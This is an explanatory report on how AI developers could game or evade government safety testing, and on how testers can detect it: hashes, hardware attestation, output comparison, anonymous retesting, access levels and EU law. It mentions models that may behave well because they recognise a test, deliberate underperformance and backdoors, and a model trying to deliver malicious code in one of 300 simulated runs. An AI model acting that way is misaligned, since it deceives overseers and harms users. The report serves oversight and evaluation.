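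Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each of which would average 70 points over many runs of a test. Scores from single runs are normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs one version once, it can expect a score of 70. If it runs each of the ten once and reports the best result, it can expect about 74.6 by chance alone, because the highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6).

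| Equally good versions tried | Expected gain from reporting the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score makes a model look safer, so the same arithmetic applies to picking the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose a government worries about any model that completes more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true rate is 52%, again with 3 points of noise. A single run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer tests ten equivalent versions, the chance that at least one scores below 50% is about 95%.

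Versions usually differ in quality, so the top scorer tends to be both better and luckier than average. If true ability varies between versions with a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 3, the top scorer of ten will score about 7.7 points above the average version. About 4.9 of those points come from higher ability and 2.8 from luck.

Running the chosen version again removes the luck from its score. This gives AISI and CAISI some protection, because they run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's scores. They lose that protection if a developer can submit several checkpoints and publicise only the most flattering government result. A second run also doesn't help if the developer chose a version that happens to suit the test questions. Testers therefore need questions the developer hasn't seen, such as the private hacking challenges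 AISI gave o1.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selection among AI models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena (now Arena). A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants anonymously, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main ranking. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of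 the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this.

How much the practice raised scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. In its reply, Arena objected that they had chosen the simulated spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

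The researchers also ran a real experiment in which they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different variants of a larger model, the variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena answered that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the best of several scores. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, since new votes eventually correct a lucky score. The ranking can still mislead people in the first weeks after a launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

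Arena also said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought Arena's initial response missed the main problem, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly drop the low scorers.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and capping the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in May 2025, is milder. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel before release, the policy labels the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although ten versions were enough for a gain of 4.6 points in the first illustration.

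A developer can also raise a model's test score by training it on the kind of questions the test asks. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but the training brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scored these answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

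### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and an "experimental chat version" of it took second place on Chatbot Arena. After testers noticed that Maverick performed differently elsewhere, LMArena added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

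The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters seem to have liked. When LMArena adjusted for style, its rank fell from second to fifth. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The drop from second to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because scores are often close together.

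Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental." But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta said that it experiments with many versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed the uneven performance on early problems at the services running the model.

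Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he had played almost no part in the Llama project since its first version and was leaving to start a new company.

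Chatbot Arena is not a government test, and neither LeCun nor Singh and colleagues suggested that a developer picked or tuned a version for AISI or CAISI. Nobody made that accusation in the public disputes over Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra either. Outsiders would struggle to recognise a case, because they seldom know how many versions a developer tried before submitting one.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

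Governments have documented this kind of deception in the car industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must by law certify every type of car sold in the country, and manufacturers must show that their cars meet its pollution limits. In the laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised this procedure. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn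 About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this kind of software.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the mismatch by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them after reports that some European diesels polluted far more in use than in tests. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars were under the limit when tested in a California government laboratory.

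Ordinary explanations did not account well for the two cars' high emissions. The cars showed no fault codes, and the road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test. The third car met the limit on every type of route except steep rural roads, so a diesel car could run cleanly on the road. The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

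Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. In September 2015, after the EPA and California regulators demanded an explanation, it admitted using the illegal software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. By then it had been selling cars with the software for about seven model years.

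The test was compulsory but still failed to catch the deception. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), an analysis for the US Congress, notes that manufacturers themselves did much of the follow-up testing on cars already in use. The EPA checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. More laboratory checks would probably not have helped, because the software would have detected them too. The European Union relied more on government testing before sale, and it also missed the deception.

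Penalties hadn't prevented it either. The EPA had been catching manufacturers that used such devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, and Honda had paid $267 million to settle a case in 1998. The law was more useful after outsiders had found the discrepancy. Regulators could demand an explanation, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The EPA also began screening cars for such software with tests that manufacturers could not predict.

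An AI developer could build something similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognise known test questions, answer them with the advertised model, and give everyone else a cheaper one. The paper presents this as a possible attack and doesn't accuse any company of it. Such a swap might be easier than Volkswagen's deception, because government testers often use special accounts that the developer has set up for them. To detect it, a tester has to compare the tested version with the one customers get.

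### Hashes of the submitted weights

The simplest check is to compare a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, taken when the developer submits them, with a hash of the product's weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on an identical file gets the same string, while changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer can give it to AISI or publish it without exposing its main trade secret. If the product's weights later have a different hash, they are not the weights the developer submitted.

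Comparing hashes takes little effort, but it proves little by itself. The developer runs both the test version and the product on its own computers, so it could provide the hash of one file while running another. A matching hash also doesn't cover the instructions and filters around the weights, so a developer could leave every weight unchanged and remove the filter that blocks requests for malware.

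A different hash doesn't necessarily mean the product behaves differently. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, a technique called quantisation. This changes the hash completely, even if the model's answers hardly change.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a way to check which file is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the procedure. The checker sends the computer a new random number. The computer's chip replies with a report containing that number and a hash of the software that the protected area loaded, and signs the report with a key that the checker can trace to the chip's manufacturer. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse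 a report from when the computer was running the right software.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that applies this to AI testing. The developer sends encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The computer hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. This statement goes into a public log. Later, the product runs in a protected area that operates only if the weights have the logged hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement, so a customer can check that the answer came from the audited model.

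The method hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer, which would suit AISI because it keeps many of its tests private. It could also catch honest mistakes, such as a company releasing the wrong version.

The prototype is a long way from running a frontier model, though. It ran a small version of Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times. When they wrote, however, such protection did not extend across several graphics chips working together, as very large models require.

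They also had to quantise the model to fit it into the protected area. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the graphics chip, partly because it could take in less text at once. Their system allows a developer to have the quantised model audited and then sell the full-precision one, with a signed record that the quantised model was made from it. Even if the record is genuine, the audit could underestimate what the full-precision model can do.

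Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer or, in the prototype, Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware. Researchers have broken the protections on this kind of hardware before. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

Attestation covers only what goes into the hash. If a developer keeps its filters outside the protected area, it can change them without affecting the signed statement. If it includes the filters and instructions in the hash, it needs a new attestation every time it corrects one of them.

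### Comparing the outputs

Testers can also compare the answers of the tested version and the public product, without help from the hardware. If the two are the same, their answers to the same requests should follow the same pattern. Individual answers will differ because models choose their words partly at random, so testers need a way to tell a real difference from chance.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted one for language models. The tester collects many answers from each version and counts the positions at which two answers to the same request have the same token. The gap between the versions is then

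average match within the tested version + average match within the product − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two answers from the tested version match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the product match at 14, and an answer from the tested version matches one from the product at only 9. The gap is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the versions were the same, the three averages would be about equal and the gap would be close to zero.

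To find out whether 8 is a large gap, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the gap again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a gap chance alone produces. If only 10 of the 1,000 random splits give a gap of 8 or more, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, so the original gap is good evidence that the versions differ.

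In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with quantised versions and with watermarked ones, which leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text so that it can be identified later. With 25 requests and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. It could also usually detect a small amount of extra training, even on material unrelated to the requests. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a very mild form of quantisation.

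The researchers then tried the method on real services. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models offered by nine companies, comparing them with the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed, while a false alarm rate of at most 1% would produce fewer than one on average by chance. Each test cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses Liang's connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

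The test doesn't show why two versions differ or whether the difference makes the product more dangerous. A service could fail it because its operator had quantised the model, made a programming error or substituted a different model. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the gap between versions and the change in accuracy on programming tasks.

Cai and colleagues found the same method much less reliable at detecting quantisation. For smaller models, it usually detected the change only about 5% of the time, no higher than its false alarm rate. They also trained AI classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals by their writing, but these did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself would not catch a determined provider, because a system instruction could make other companies' models claim to be Llama.

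A provider can make a swap even harder to detect by substituting the model for only some requests. If another model answers a tenth of requests, the average difference between the provider's answers and the genuine model's is a tenth of what it would be under a full swap. Gao's measure squares that difference, so the result falls to a hundredth (0.1² = 0.01), and the tester needs far more answers to detect the swap.

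Testers can get stronger evidence from log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible token. But Cai and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, OpenAI supplied them for only up to 20 tokens at each position and Anthropic did not supply them. A government could ask for them in an access agreement.

A swap is harder to detect when the tested model is unreleased. Anyone can download Llama and generate genuine answers for comparison, but only the developer and its invited testers have access to an unreleased Claude or GPT checkpoint. To compare the tested version with the product later, AISI would have to save a set of answers during the test or keep its access to that version. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access also makes it harder for developers to publicise only their best runs. The saved answers need to come from a version with the product's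 normal safeguards, because a helpful-only version, which lacks them, would differ greatly from the product even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

Researchers have since used output comparison to investigate unofficial resellers of AI models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined Gao's test with a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. Both methods gave evidence that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as genuine, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

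Detection methods can also produce false accusations. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that earlier methods compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration. If an honest company rewrites its system instructions or changes a setting, the product may look like a substitute. This sensitivity is partly useful to government testers, because new instructions can affect safety even when the weights stay the same. They would still have to ask the developer what had changed, and the law determines whether it must answer.

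Outside auditors usually can't control a product's settings or see the company's logs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore tries to detect a swap using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some products show their users.

### Buying the product and testing it again

Government testers could open ordinary accounts, pay the normal price and repeat their tests without telling the developer, which would be the closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road tests. This would test everything a customer gets, including filters, instructions and the choice of which model answers. If the accounts look ordinary and the questions are new, the developer can't easily give the testers special treatment.

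A useful comparison may take many runs. Suppose the tested version completed 60% of a set of harmful tasks and testers want to know whether the public version completes 50% or less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, they need nearly 400 attempts with each version. Ten attempts, as in AISI's network tests of Claude Mythos Preview, can reveal only a large change.

Repeating hacking or biology tests from an ordinary account is also likely to trigger the developer's misuse monitoring. A ban would suggest that the safeguards work, but it would end the test. Testers also can't buy access to internal models, and restricted ones such as Mythos 5.2 are hard to get anonymously.

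The table shows how well each method would detect particular changes after a government test.

| Change | Hash of the weights | Attestation | Comparing outputs | Anonymous retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product uses different weights | Only if someone can hash the weights actually in use | Yes | Usually, unless the versions write very similarly | If the scores change enough |
| New instructions, same weights | No | Only if the hash covers instructions | Often | If the scores change enough |
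| A weaker filter, same weights | No | Only if the hash covers filters | Only if some requests would trigger the filter | Yes, if the test includes such requests |
| Another model answers a tenth of requests | No | Yes, if customers check every answer | Rarely | Rarely |
| Known testers get a safer model than customers | No | Yes, if both testers and customers check | Not from the testers' usual accounts | Yes, if the developer doesn't recognise the new accounts |

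None of these methods would catch a developer that tried ten versions, submitted the one that scored highest by luck and then released it, because the tested version and the product would be identical. Testers can deal with this by using new questions and asking how many versions the developer tried.

AISI and CAISI could start saving answers and retesting products from ordinary accounts without waiting for better hardware. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of public AI services for changes in behaviour or settings. They also recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. They judge that auditors could rule out serious deception by a developer only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, which is not yet feasible. The best current audits, in their view, reach only the lowest level.

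## Limits on time, access and publication

A tester can receive the model that customers will use and still learn little about it. The developer may allow only a few days for testing, share almost nothing about how it trained the model, or keep the right to cut parts of the report. The developer can still truthfully announce that an outside body tested the model before release.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a deliberately small set meant to establish quickly the most the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and the set was too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR therefore had to rely on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR wrote that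 a more confident answer would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

### What testers can see

In their January 2026 paper on access for outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues separate three things a developer can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also let them use versions without safeguards. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log probabilities, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while working) and its gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the output).

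A developer can give evaluators more or less detail about the training data, the product's instructions and tools, the safeguards, and its own test results. In 2025, for example, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR had to take that on trust. With full transcripts of the internal tests, an evaluator could check whether a low score was due to the model lacking an ability or to a badly run test.

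Charnock and colleagues combine the three restrictions into access levels.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can discover |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards; an outline of the training data; details of the safeguards; brief statements about the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | Obvious flaws and a rough idea of dangerous capabilities |
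| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, log probabilities and the filters' responses; a description of how the developer ran its own tests; at least 20 business days | Abilities that appear only after extra training, better estimates of how often the model does something, and weak points in the filters |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus white-box access; the developer's full test reports and filter settings; more than 20 business days | Behaviour that may never show in the answers, such as deliberate underperformance or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes what the model does) |

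They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a large jump in capability, and possibly AL3 for models whose release depends on the test result. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. The case for AL3 is less certain because it rests on research with models whose weights are public. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

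Generous terms in one respect only partly make up for tight limits in another. A tester who can read the whole training dataset will still struggle to find a backdoor if they can only send requests to the model, and will not get through the dataset if they have only three days.

The scheme is a better guide to depth than to time. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum period, and the paper says AL1 evaluators lack the time to design their own tests, although it says elsewhere that 20 business days is enough.

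### How long testers get

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes it as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. By their standard, that was too short for even the lowest access level, regardless of what else Anthropic provided.

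A week is usually enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones, repair those that break or follow up a strange result. Apollo had such a result when it tested Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and checking this takes new experiments.

Few access periods for 2026 are public. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half of what the European code recommends, and its summary of the Mythos 5 test does not include the length of access. The lengths of AISI's and CAISI's own tests of this year's models do not appear to be public either. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 weekdays, so its maximum is about equal to the minimum that the European code considers appropriate.

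Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. They may not have counted this work because AISI was attacking a series of prototypes rather than evaluating one finished model.

Developers can reasonably object that long tests delay releases and have to start on versions that may differ from the finished product.

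### How many runs a finding needs

Time also limits how many runs testers can do, and therefore how rare a problem they can find. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it behaves well in all 60 runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.049. At 95% confidence, 60 clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

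Finding a rare behaviour takes far more work. If a model does something once in a thousand runs, the number of runs (n) that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

In the table below, testers can complete 100 runs per business day.

| Business days | Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if every run is clean | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour |
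|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 86% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

With a week's access, the testers would probably miss the behaviour. If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

In AISI's October study, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. But test runs are seldom independent, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The 300 runs covered only 100 scenarios, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. Testers learn more from new scenarios than from repeats, but new scenarios take longer to write.

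Deeper access to a model can replace some test runs. If a harmful action depends on the model choosing a particular word with a probability of 0.001, a tester who can see log probabilities can read that probability from a single run instead of doing thousands of runs to see the word appear. This helps much less with long agent tasks, where harm may result from many small choices.

### Who controls the report

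Private evaluators have published more than governments about the terms on which they report, and METR's dealings with Anthropic are the best-documented case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer didn't intend). The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without changing its conclusions.

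METR agreed in its review that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

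METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. The two reviews are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates public criticism from evaluators it has invited. They can't rule out that a veto leads an evaluator to soften a draft before the company reads it.

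METR's terms have since improved. Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the METR team that now works inside the company, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk freely.

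METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. This possible disagreement is important, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence that would help them settle it.

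Deeper access seems to have made the evidence harder to publish. The October reviewers saw one document and had nothing redacted, while the November team saw far more but could publish less of the evidence that had persuaded it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have helped if they had seen it.

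*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more general reason for publishing the evidence. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established rules, but Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only their verdicts, the field can't develop the standards that would make those verdicts reliable. This applies most strongly to verdicts about loss of control, because a verdict on whether a filter blocks a known attack depends much less on the evaluator's judgement.

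### Secrecy and independence in US testing

The US government has withheld much about its own testing. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised its voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News found in September that the framework was still unpublished.

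The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are sensible reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train a model on published hacking challenges, and detailed results might show attackers which model to use. These reasons do not clearly justify hiding the procedure, such as how long officials may keep a model or what happens when they find a serious flaw. NIST published a detailed account of the o1 test in 2024, including the methods and many of the scores.

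CAISI's own reports have also become scarce. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. That report relied on several unnamed people. In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August, but it didn't say who had made the decision. There is therefore good support that the centre cut back its publishing, but the claim that the administration ordered this still relies on the unnamed sources.

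The halt was partial, at least at first. More than a month after the reported order, NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came out in mid-July. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception because assessing foreign models is part of CAISI's job. Either way, the public could read about a Chinese competitor's abilities after equivalent reports on American models had stopped.

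The centre has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The plan to transfer three senior officials, which Reuters relayed from The Information in October, would have them report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

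Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from AISI, and it refused to release the framework documents. If all these reports are right, an office that helps manage the American testers also has a say in whether foreign testers get early access and what the public learns about the process.

A tester can be close to political leaders and still be reliable. AISI is part of the British government, but it published an account of its own mistakes in the July incident. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. If an official called a dangerous car safe, outsiders could notice by checking those results. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but because the reports are unpublished, outsiders would have little chance of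 noticing if it did.

Not all industry pressure is for weaker testing. By August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

### Security, trade secrets and possible remedies

Developers do have secrets that evaluators could expose. Charnock and colleagues explain that log probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that a skilled attacker with white-box access might recover some of its weights. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Anthropic says it can't publish some information, including details about its computing power and training.

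Many of the technical remedies are ordinary. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators study the model through a controlled interface. It can issue temporary accounts that close automatically, log every file an evaluator opens, or require people to read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Secure enclaves, the protected areas of a computer that attestation relies on, are less mature and still need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

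For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing documents to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This seems a weaker solution, since evaluators who can't see the originals have no good way to check the summaries. METR also relied on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but its staff could read the underlying records.

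Before a test starts, the company and the evaluator can agree by contract on a minimum number of days for testing, a deadline for the company's comments and the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the evaluator's conclusions.

A short statement about redactions also helps, and takes a company almost no effort. In its report on the risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. AISI and CAISI could attach a similar statement to anything they publish, covering redactions by governments as well as by developers.

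Outsiders can learn from such a statement that something important is missing, but it doesn't let anyone examine the missing material. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Under that arrangement, officials could have checked the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. The most obvious US government body to receive such evidence would be CAISI, which has stopped publishing its own research.

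## Laws that already compel access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to an AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Britain and the United States have no equivalent law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish documents, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor, but none of these laws requires a developer to give government testers access to its models.

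### The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, have extra duties to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

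The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models that were on the market before the rules took effect generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). None of this year's frontier models qualify for the extension, because they all came to market after the rules took effect.

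The Commission's mildest power is to ask for information. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. A provider that doesn't respond, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

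The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a model. The office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Releasing a new model is not one of the grounds, so developers have no standing duty to submit each one.

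The Commission can request far more access than AISI or CAISI usually get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it among the things officials can request access to. They may request "all levels of access granted to employees" and more. They set a deadline and can specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. The provider may not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation, which presumably rules out tight usage limits.

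The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions, but it doesn't prevent the provider from preparing a special version of the model for testing, because the provider still supplies the access.

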